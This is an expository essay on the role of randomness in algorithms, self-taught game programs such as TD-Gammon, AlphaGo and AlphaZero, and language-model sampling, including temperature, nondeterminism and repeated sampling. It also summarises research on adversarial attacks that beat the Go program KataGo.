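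In 1997, Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved that every decision problem a fast randomized algorithm can solve also has a fast deterministic algorithm, provided that some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates for inputs of one length, and the condition allows a different circuit for each length. A problem this hard makes it possible to build a pseudo-random generator whose output no fast algorithm can distinguish from real randomness.

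The seeds for this generator can be very short. For example, there are only about a million 20-bit seeds, so a deterministic program can run the randomised algorithm once with each seed and take the majority answer. If the algorithm is right for 99 per cent of truly random strings, it must also be right for nearly 99 per cent of the seeds, because otherwise its errors would distinguish the generator's output from real randomness.

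Even if P = BPP, removing randomness could make a program a million times slower, as in this example. The conjecture rules out only speedups from randomness that outgrow every fixed power of the input's length. It is also compatible with Aaronson's puzzle, because a program that reads all million bits still finishes in polynomial time.

### Yudkowsky's case against noise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argued in *Worse Than Random* (2008) that if adding randomness improves an algorithm, some part of the algorithm must have been doing worse than random, and that anyone who knows this should be able to use that knowledge to design a better algorithm without randomness.

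His example is a lock with 160,000 combinations. A program that tries 0-0-0-0 forever improves if it draws combinations at random instead. But the improvement depends on knowing that a combination that has failed will fail again. A program that makes full use of this knowledge never repeats a combination, which halves the average number of attempts compared with random drawing, as with the deck of cards. For a three-number dial lock that accepts numbers up to two places off, trying only every fifth number reduces the attempts by a factor of about 125.

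Yudkowsky also observed that programmers who want a better search adjust the probabilities of different steps rather than looking for a purer source of noise. In support, he cited the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that any randomised method has a non-randomised alternative that works better but takes more thought.

He tested his view on an algorithm that combines predictions from several experts. Each expert starts with a weight of 1, and the program halves an expert's weight each time that expert is wrong. One version predicts the answer with the most weight. When it errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer, so the total falls by at least a quarter. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 100 mistakes, this version makes at most 250 mistakes. Another version chooses each answer with a probability equal to its share of the weight, and it makes at most about 145 mistakes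 on average.

The randomised version has the better guarantee, but Yudkowsky pointed out that both guarantees are upper limits that allow for data chosen to cause as many mistakes as possible. If whoever chooses the data also has the random numbers, the randomised version's guarantee no longer holds. On ordinary data, the randomised version may do worse. If the answer with 75 per cent of the weight is right 75 per cent of the time, always choosing it gives 25 per cent errors, while choosing it only 75 per cent of the time gives 37.5 per cent. One reader simulated experts who made independent errors and found that the randomised version did worse on average, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

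Yudkowsky accepted that randomness helps against an intelligent adversary, as in cryptography or rock-paper-scissors, but thought it made little sense to prepare for an adversary when the environment is not one. Aaronson replied that computer scientists want a method that works for all inputs because they often do not know which ones the world will supply, not because they assume it is hostile.

Quicksort, a common method for sorting lists, supports Aaronson's view. It picks one item, compares every other item with it, and then sorts the smaller and larger items separately. A simple version that always picks the first item needs 499,500 comparisons for a list of 1,000 items that is already in order. This can happen without an adversary, since people often sort lists that are already sorted. Picking items at random takes about 11,000 comparisons on average for any list of 1,000 distinct items.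 Picking the middle item also solves the problem for sorted lists, as Yudkowsky's principle would suggest, but the program is still slow on some other lists. With random picks, the programmer doesn't have to anticipate those lists.

Yudkowsky made a second exception for cases where using all the available knowledge would take more effort than it is worth. This makes his principle easier to defend but less useful as practical advice, because many programmers randomise for exactly that reason. The averaging proof confirms the core of his argument for known distributions. The absent-minded driver is a more serious problem for Jaynes's maxim, because however long the driver thinks before setting out, he can't find a fixed plan that earns more than 1 unless he has more memory.

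### Unpredictable, irregular or neither

Some of these results require a random source that an opponent cannot predict. Others require only irregularity, meaning that the source's choices have no harmful connection with the problem, even if someone could predict them.

| Result | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Even results in matching pennies, and balanced bluffing | Choices that the opponent cannot predict |
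| Repeated choice against an adversary | Choices that the adversary cannot predict |
| Prime testing and quicksort, if nobody chooses inputs to defeat the program | Irregular choices, for speed or simplicity |
| Aaronson's bits | Irregular choices unrelated to the arrangement; unpredictable ones if an adversary arranges the bits |
| The absent-minded driver | A signal that varies independently of his memory |
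| Perfect play in chess and checkers | Neither |
| Finite decisions with a known state and known probabilities | Neither |
| Best average result over a known distribution of inputs | Neither |

Ashby's chess machine needs at most irregularity, because the rules of chess stay the same whatever candidates the machine tries. Even a machine that must be unpredictable does not need physical randomness during play. Libratus could use a pseudo-random generator against the professionals if they did not know the seed. If they knew both the seed and the program's strategy, they could work out what it would do with each possible hand, and so infer much more about its cards from every bet.

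## From TD-Gammon to AlphaZero: where chance enters a self-taught player

In games where both players see everything, the best play can follow a fixed plan, but a learning program still has to find that plan. Many such programs learn by *self-play*, playing against copies of themselves. A program that follows fixed rules and always starts from the same position will repeat the same game and learn about very few positions, so something has to vary the games. Samuel made one side open with seven different moves in turn, while in backgammon the dice vary them.

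### Backgammon and its dice

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, wrote TD-Gammon, a backgammon program whose evaluation function was a *neural network*. The network passes numbers describing the position through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the results and scales the total to fit a fixed range. The final units estimate how likely each side is to win. Training sets the weights within a layout chosen by the designer.

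The network began with random weights, as Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*. After each roll, the program scored every legal move and always played the highest-scoring one, for both sides. Its first games often took hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game between people.

Like Samuel's program, TD-Gammon corrected each estimate with a later one. If *Y*ₜ is the network's estimate at step *t*, the rule changes the weights *w* by

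*w*ₜ₊₁ − *w*ₜ = α(*Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ) × the sum, for *k* from 1 to *t*, of λᵗ⁻ᵏ∇*Y*ₖ

The small number α sets the step size, and ∇*Y*ₖ gives the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate at step *k*. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far back a correction reaches. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The position just before the rise gets a correction based on the full 0.10, the one before that 0.07, and the one before that 0.049. This rule spreads the credit over all the earlier positions, whereas Samuel's program had to credit a single one. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

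TD-Gammon's learning rule involves no chance. The only random elements in its training were the starting weights and the dice, and a seeded generator can make both repeatable.

A network given only the positions of the pieces, with 40 units in its middle layer, learned to play at a strong intermediate level in 200,000 games. It was about as good as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. For TD-Gammon he added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, such as the strength of a blockade. In 1991 the first version lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. A later version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. According to the encyclopedia entry *TD-Gammon*, the program lost a 100-game series to the world champion by eight points in 1998.

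TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", moving a piece to a valuable point where the opponent could easily hit it. TD-Gammon instead separated the two pieces furthest from home. A few top players tried this after Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments. Tesauro had supplied the program's features and learning rule, but the move went against expert opinion at the time.

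Testing the new opening also involved chance. In a method called a rollout, a program finishes the game thousands of times from each candidate move, with different dice rolls, and compares the average results. Players could therefore check the recommended move without knowing why the network rated it highest.

Tesauro thought the dice had helped the program learn. They led it into positions it would not otherwise have reached, helped ensure that even games between random players ended, and made the value of a position change gradually as the position changed. He expected programs for games without dice to need another source of variety, such as random starting positions or moves chosen by probability. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (1994), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, had already chosen moves partly at random for this reason, reducing the randomness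 as training went on. Their simplest network still needed 659,000 games to beat a weak public program.

### Random changes in place of a learning rule

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair suspected that much of TD-Gammon's success came from backgammon itself rather than from Tesauro's learning rule. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), they tested this by replacing the rule with something close to Ashby's scheme of random variation and selection. They started with a champion network whose 3,980 weights were all zero. At each step they made a challenger by adding small random numbers to the champion's weights, and the two networks played a few games. The networks played in pairs of games, with the same dice and the order of play reversed, to reduce the effect of luck. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, Pollack and Blair moved the champion's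 weights 5 per cent of the way towards the challenger's. Later they required larger margins.

After 100,000 rounds, the network won about 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good public program. Pollack and Blair's best network won 45 per cent. The first result was partly luck, because only one of ten reruns with the same settings produced a competitive player. When they raised the winning margin required of challengers according to how often challengers were succeeding, instead of at fixed times, all ten runs produced one.

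They attributed the success to features of the game. While the two sides can still hit each other's pieces, the chance of winning usually stays between about 15 and 85 per cent, so nearly every position offers something to gain or lose. The dice also prevent a self-taught player from settling into a narrow set of games that never expose its weaknesses.

Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied that that paper's results were much weaker than his own. His 1992 network with the same number of middle units won nearly 56 per cent of its games against Pubeval. He estimated that this put it 400 to 550 rating points ahead, at least the gap between an average tournament player and a world-class one. When he repeated the co-evolution experiment, his best network won 41 per cent, and its weights stayed so small that it could calculate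 little more than a weighted sum of its inputs.

Random changes and selection were therefore enough to produce a respectable player, which supports Pollack and Blair's point about the game. But Tesauro's deterministic rule learned considerably more from the same game. Both methods were used with dice, so the comparison does not show how TD-Gammon would have done without them.

### AlphaGo and move 37

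In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory and capture each other's stones. For decades, the best programs played at amateur level. In March 2016, AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Google said the result surprised the company too.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used two networks, a policy network that suggested moves and a value network that predicted the winner. The team first trained the program on thousands of expert games and then had it play against versions of itself. During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks with a look-ahead search that also used random playouts. In each playout, it started from a position reached in the search, quickly played the game to the end, choosing moves partly at random, and recorded who won.

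Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, tested what random playouts added to AlphaGo. The program was stronger than all other Go programs even without them, but a version that gave equal weight to the value network and the playouts won at least 95 per cent of its games against versions that used only one. AlphaGo's successors did not use playouts.

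On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players often make this kind of move nearer the edge, but rarely so far into the open board at that stage. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that commentators first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in the right place to help AlphaGo win.

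DeepMind put the chance that a human would play the move at about 1 in 10,000, a figure that Google Arts & Culture attributes to AlphaGo's own calculations. AlphaGo had learned from expert games to estimate how likely a person was to make each move, so the figure is a model's estimate. It is hard to check, because observers would need tens of thousands of comparable positions to see whether people play such moves once in 10,000. The figure also doesn't measure how good a move is. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game received the same estimate and helped him win.

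AlphaGo's makers could foresee that it would sometimes depart from human habits, since they had used self-play to take it beyond imitation and designed a search that could override the policy network. They could not have listed its moves in advance, because Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions and the position before move 37 depended on Lee's choices as well as AlphaGo's. They also lacked the skill at Go to find the move themselves and build it in. Afterwards they could inspect the program's calculations to see how it had rated the move.

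AlphaGo's makers might not have predicted the move even by running a copy of the program on the position beforehand, because the match version used random playouts and spread its work over many machines. The playouts may have affected how the program rated the move, but they do not explain why a stone on the fifth line was good.

Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, calls the move a glimpse of creativity but thinks true invention would require more, such as inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go.

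### A tree search that draws no random numbers

DeepMind's next two programs learned without human games. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero. It started from random weights, and its only built-in knowledge was the rules and a few facts about the board, such as its symmetry. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Later that year, Silver, Hubert and colleagues described AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, shogi and Go.

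Both programs use a single network that gives each move a probability *P* and estimates who will win. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one simulation at a time. In each position that it passes through, it selects the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N*ₜₒₜₐₗ / (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, *N* is the number of those simulations, *N*ₜₒₜₐₗ is the number for all moves in the position, and *c* is a constant. The second part is a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has seldom tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update the averages along the path that led there.

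Suppose that *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 visits to the moves in a position.

| Move | Probability *P* | Visits *N* | Average result *Q* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.40 | 0.150 | 0.550 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.633 |

The search tries C next, although C has the worst average so far. If this simulation returns −0.30, C's average drops to 0.10 and its bonus to about 0.25, for a total of 0.35, and the search returns to A. Without drawing a random number, the program has tried an unpromising move to learn more about it, which researchers call *exploration*.

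After the last simulation, a program playing at full strength chooses the move with the most visits. The method is still called Monte Carlo tree search, after the casino, because earlier versions relied on random playouts, which AlphaZero replaces with the network's evaluation. With the same network, position and settings, and with simulations finishing in the same order, the search always chooses the same move. Running simulations in parallel can change that order, and parallel search can have a similar effect in Stockfish.

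AlphaGo Zero's search kept one random step. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't affect the rules, so the program gave the network one of the eight equivalent versions of each new position, picked at random. AlphaZero's designers dropped this step because chess and shogi lack the symmetry. AlphaZero still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40 at Go, and *Learning to Play* (2026) finds it interesting that it did so without exploiting the symmetry. But the designers had also changed other parts of the training, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the random step.

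These programs bear on Ashby's question about judgment. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, yet AlphaZero won 28 games of a 100-game match, drew 72 and lost none. Critics objected that the match conditions, including the fixed minute per move and the memory available to Stockfish, did not suit Stockfish, but AlphaZero clearly did not win by examining more positions.

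AlphaGo Zero is an even closer test. A player that chose its network's top-rated move without looking ahead reached 3,055 on the team's rating scale. The 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had used search to beat the European champion 5–0, was rated 3,144. A machine can therefore judge moves far better than most people, and almost certainly better than most of its designers, without looking ahead. Ashby was right that this was possible, but whether such a machine needs a random source depends on how its network learns.

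### Noise and sampling during self-play

AlphaGo Zero's designers added chance to its training in two places. One was the root of the search, the position in which the program has to move. There the program set each move's probability to 75 per cent of the network's figure plus 25 per cent of a random number. The random numbers for all the moves added up to 1, and the designers' settings usually gave most of that total to a few moves.

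A move might have a probability of only 1 in 10,000, like AlphaGo's estimate for move 37. With *c* equal to 1 and 1,600 simulations, as in AlphaGo Zero's training, the bonus for such a move if untried reaches only 0.0001 × 40, or 0.004, so the search will probably never try it. If the noise happens to give the move a share of 0.2, its probability in the search rises to about 0.05 and its bonus can reach 2. The search will then almost certainly try it, and will drop it if the results are bad.

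AlphaZero scaled the noise to the number of legal moves in each game. *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias in AlphaZero* notes that the best balance between trying new moves and using known good ones appears to differ between games.

The other random step was choosing which move to play. For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero chose each move with probability proportional to its visits, instead of always taking the most visited one. If three moves had 1,200, 300 and 100 of the 1,600 visits, it played them with probabilities of 75, 19 and 6 per cent. A setting called the *temperature* controls how evenly a program spreads its choices, and at a temperature of zero the program always takes the top-rated option. AlphaGo Zero's temperature was 1 for these 30 moves and practically zero afterwards.

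The AlphaZero paper says this sampling applies to every move. But Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) reports that DeepMind's published pseudocode, an outline of the program, used it only for the first 15 moves. Leela's developers hoped the shorter period would improve their program's endgames, because a program that expects random mistakes from its opponent overrates drawn positions.

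DeepMind also sometimes used chance in matches, to avoid repeating games. In some games against Stockfish, AlphaZero chose at random among opening moves it rated within 1 per cent of the best. Leela Chess Zero's developers were surprised that this raised AlphaZero's win rate. The Chess Programming Wiki reports that it led to more losses against a version of Stockfish with a fixed library of openings. Both accounts can be true, because the opponents differed and because wins and losses can both rise when there are fewer draws.

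Silver and colleagues did not publish a comparison with training runs that left out the root noise or the sampled moves, so their results show that self-play works with these steps but not how much it depends on them. If both steps were removed, with a fixed network and a repeatable search, the 25,000 games AlphaGo Zero played in each round of training would all be identical. Self-play therefore needs some source of variety, but a long list of different starting positions, played in a fixed order, could provide it.

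Later research has mostly replaced one random step with another. Danihelka and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, dropped the root noise and instead randomly drew a few different candidate moves for the search to compare. Their method outperformed the original when the program could run only a few simulations.

### Why the starting weights must differ

The networks also started with random weights. The usual reason is that units that start identical stay identical. Suppose a small network has one input, two middle units and no squeezing step. The input is 2, and each middle unit has an input weight of 0.5 and an output weight of 1. Both units produce 1, so the output is 2, but the right answer is 3.

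Training usually works by *gradient descent*, which changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error, in proportion to how strongly that weight affects the error. With a step size of 0.1, both input weights rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and both output weights rise from 1 to 1.1. The output becomes 3.08, which is closer to 3. The units are still identical, though, so they will receive identical corrections at every later step. However long training lasts, the two units can do no more than one unit with a larger output weight.

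If the input weights start at 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the first step changes the output weights to 1.08 and 1.12. From then on the units receive different corrections and can learn different things. The starting weights only need to differ, so a designer can choose different numbers without drawing them at random. Pollack and Blair's experiment started with all the weights at zero, and the random changes made the units different.

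Zhao, Schäfer and Anandkumar (2022) tested fixed starting weights in *ZerO Initialization*. In the simplest case, each unit starts with one weight set to one and the rest set to zero, so it copies a single input, and units differ because each copies a different one. They showed that when a layer has more units than the layer before it, training may fail to make full use of the extra units, which have no input of their own to copy. They solved this with a fixed pattern of ones and minus ones, scaled to a suitable size.

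Their network misclassified about 5.1 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and about 23.4 per cent in the much larger ImageNet. Both error rates were practically the same as with ordinary random weights. Training still used the images in random order, so the experiment removed only one source of chance.

More recently, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Sinusoidal Initialization*, used sine waves to set the starting weights of image and language models. They reported final accuracy 4.9 per cent higher on average than with standard methods, and training about a fifth faster. The average depends on which models and training settings the researchers included, but the result is further evidence that random starting weights are a convenience.

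### Training without random batches

Most networks learn from *mini-batches*, small groups of examples drawn at random from the training data. AlphaZero made 700,000 updates, each based on 4,096 positions from its games. A mini-batch gives only a rough estimate of the correction that the full data would produce, and many researchers believed the resulting noise helped networks do well on new examples.

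Geiping and colleagues (2022) tested this belief in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and by *full-batch* training, in which every update uses all 50,000 training images. The ordinary network classified 95.7 per cent of the test images correctly. Simply switching to full batches lowered this to about 75 per cent. However, full-batch training made only one update per pass through the data, while the ordinary method made several hundred.

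They then trained the full-batch network for longer, limited the size of each update and added a penalty that imitated the known effects of mini-batch noise. With these changes, it also reached 95.7 per cent. The changes could therefore replace noise in this case, but they required extra tuning and much more computation per update. The result covers one kind of task on a fairly small dataset, and the networks still started with random weights.

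These experiments cannot show what AlphaZero would do without chance, because a self-taught player's moves determine which positions it sees next, whereas an image classifier learns from the same photographs regardless of its outputs. In both cases, random weights and mini-batches could probably be replaced by fixed ones. Variety in the games is harder to do without, because a player that never reaches a kind of position cannot learn how to handle it.

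AlphaGo Zero's training system played games, trained the network and tested new versions at the same time. Its training would be hard to reproduce exactly even with recorded seeds, because timing would affect the result, as it does when Stockfish runs on several threads.

### A trap that amateurs could use

Even millions of varied games can leave serious gaps in a self-taught player's skill. KataGo, a free program built on AlphaZero's methods, plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at settings strong enough to beat the best human players, yet amateurs could beat the attacker.

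The attacker trapped KataGo by inducing it to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late and lost all the stones in it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned this method by studying the attacker's games. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without help from a computer during play.

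KataGo's weights had determined this weakness before anyone knew about it. Its developers controlled every part of the training and could watch as many games as they liked, but ordinary games almost never tested for it. Self-play had the same limitation, because both sides wrongly evaluated the ring as safe.

Repairing the fault has proved difficult. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained attackers. KataGo's developers had added examples of the trap to its training, but a new attacker beat the improved version in 91 per cent of games. The researchers also trained a program against a series of attackers, each designed to beat the program's previous version. It resisted the attackers it had met, but a new one won 81 per cent of games. A program with a different type of network lost 78 per cent of its games. Most of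 the successful attacks were variations on the ring.

The defences helped against known attacks. But the developers could not correct the general mistake just by showing the program examples of it, even after they understood the trap well enough to explain it to a beginner.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

A network can also contain useful knowledge that its designers lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of this knowledge from the chess version of AlphaZero and teach it to people.

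For any position, one of the network's layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that were consistently stronger along the lines of play AlphaZero preferred than along worse alternatives. They treated each pattern as a possible concept, such as a type of plan.

They then filtered the concepts in two ways. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether this version chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To test whether the concept was new, they compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from human games and kept concepts that fitted AlphaZero's play better than human play.

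In the final test, four leading grandmasters first solved a set of positions on their own, then studied similar positions alongside AlphaZero's preferred moves, and finally solved new ones. All four did better in the last stage than in the first. The positions often called for unusual plans, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage or making a quiet move where a player would expect an attack.

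With only four participants, the size of the gain is uncertain, and some of it may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The researchers gave the grandmasters examples without explaining each concept in words, so they could improve without anyone stating what AlphaZero had learned. Still, the grandmasters picked up from a few positions some of what the program had learned years earlier from 44 million games against itself.

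## Language models: what sampling does and whether it can be removed

AlphaGo Zero chose its early moves in training games at random, in proportion to how often its search had visited them. A *language model*, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually chooses each word in a similar way. The network computes how likely each possible continuation is, and a separate routine then picks one. Only that routine uses random numbers, so developers can turn the randomness off with a single setting. This makes language models convenient for testing what randomness contributes.

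### From scores to a chosen token

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them or more. If *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the program gives that token the probability

*e*^(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / (the sum of *e*^(*s*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*)

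Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the" and only three tokens can follow.

| Token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| mat | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
| sofa | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0% |
| roof | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

The formula does not work at temperature zero, so the program takes the token with the highest score, which is called *greedy decoding*. At other temperatures the program draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, numbers up to 0.665 give "mat", those from there to 0.910 give "sofa", and the rest give "roof". A draw of 0.70 gives "sofa" at temperature 1 but "mat" at temperature 0.5.

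The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. Every later score depends on that token, so two answers that differ in one early word can end up very different. Many systems also exclude very unlikely tokens. A common setting keeps only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches 95 per cent, which would remove "roof" at temperature 0.5 but not at 1.

If the draws come from a seeded generator, recording the seed should make an answer repeatable. Greedy decoding involves no draws, so it should be repeatable without a seed. On most commercial services, however, the same question can still get different answers at temperature zero.

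### Why answers differ at temperature zero

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, Horace He and his colleagues identified why a language model can answer the same request differently at temperature zero. At that setting, they gave Alibaba's large model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

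The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

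The order of the additions varies because servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the software splits its sums differently for small and large batches to keep the processor busy. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, so one person's answer can change with the number of other people using the service. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because thousands of calculations run in parallel and finish at unpredictable times, but when He's team repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical.

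The team rewrote the three operations that add up long lists of numbers so that each adds them in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the team had put little work into making it fast. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on this work.

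The server's answers are determined, because the same requests in the same batches would get the same answers. But each user sends only one of those requests and cannot see or repeat the others, so the variation looks random to them. Setting the temperature to zero is therefore not enough to make a service repeatable. It is also unnecessary, because once the arithmetic is consistent, a sampled answer with a recorded seed is as repeatable as a greedy one.

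### Greedy and sampled answers compared

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which does not always lead to the most probable answer. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, while another opening has 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and produces an answer with a probability of 0.30, although the second leads to one with 0.36. So it is not obvious in advance whether greedy or sampled answers will be more accurate.

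When a model gives only one answer per question, greedy decoding and sampling often differ little in score. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested three *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. On 500 competition mathematics problems, greedy decoding scored 71.8, 74.6 and 46.8 per cent, compared with 71.1, 76.0 and 46.2 per cent for sampling at temperature 0.6. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, greedy decoding did as well as sampling or better in all four comparisons, but the biggest gap, 6.7 percentage points, amounts to two problems out of 30.

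*Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49 correct answers out of 156 at temperature 0, 50 at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 at 1. The paper suggests that random exploration can help with mathematics, but one extra correct answer is very little evidence for that. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), which tests how well models write programs that generate three-dimensional shapes, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro both did about equally well at 0, 0.7 and 1, and worst at 2.

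Sampling lowers accuracy when a task leaves little room for variation. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tests whether a model can write out a nested expression and then recover it from what it wrote. The accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 35.7 per cent at temperature 0 to 13.9 per cent at temperature 1, with the largest drop on the most deeply nested expressions. Small risks of error add up in such tasks. If every token must be right and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, only 37 per cent of 100-token answers will be right.

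Sampling helps most with *reasoning models*, which write out many steps before they answer. With greedy decoding, these models sometimes repeat the same passage until they reach their length limit. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B did this in 30 per cent of its responses, while its teacher, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, hardly ever did. Higher temperatures removed most loops, but small models trained this way still wrote much longer responses than their teachers. Randomness seems to get a model out of a loop without correcting the errors that led to it.

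Heavy compression can cause the same problem. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its weights reduced to two bits each. Moving from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.6 raised its accuracy from 60.6 to 65.0 per cent and cut the share of looping responses from 28.8 to 18.0 per cent. A smaller model compressed in the same way stayed at 16 to 17 per cent with either setting. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops.

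### Repeated sampling

The main advantage of sampling appears when a model can try the same problem many times. A greedy model that fails once will fail 100 times if nothing else varies. If a sampled answer is right with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent tries is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has an 18 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries and an 87 per cent chance in 100. A model's *pass@k* is the share of problems it solves at least once in *k* tries.

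The 87 per cent applies to a problem that the model solves on 2 per cent of tries. An average of 2 per cent across many problems can give a different result. If the model has a 4 per cent chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, its average is also 2 per cent, but 100 tries at each will solve only about 49 per cent of the problems.

The user also needs a way to recognise the right answer. For a computer program this can be a set of tests, and for a formal proof it can be software that checks every step. Without a check, the user might take the most common answer, but this fails if the right one appears in 2 per cent of tries and a particular wrong one in 10 per cent. When right answers are this rare, even a small error rate in the check matters. If the check accepts every right answer but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones, about a third of the answers it accepts will be wrong.

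Zhang and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter base model solved 10 per cent of 120 AIME problems on average in a single try, but 62 per cent at least once in 256 tries. Some of this could be luck, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a program guessing uniformly at random would get a given answer right at least once in 256 tries about 23 per cent of the time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025) checked for lucky guesses by reading the working behind correct answers to problems that a base model rarely solved. They could clearly judge six such problems from one year's AIME, and the model had produced at least one sound solution for five of them.

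### Learning from a group of answers

Developers use the same variety to train reasoning models. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns from rewards, and for mathematics and programming an automatic check can supply them. A popular method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has the model write a group of answers to each problem. The check gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. The training program then scores every answer against its own group:

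(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. In a group of 16 answers with one right, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the right answer scores +3.87 and each wrong one −0.26. Training makes the tokens in the right answer more likely and those in the wrong ones slightly less likely. The basic method applies an answer's score to all of its tokens, so a mistaken step in a right answer gets the same credit as the steps that mattered. This is the problem of credit assignment, which Samuel had also faced.

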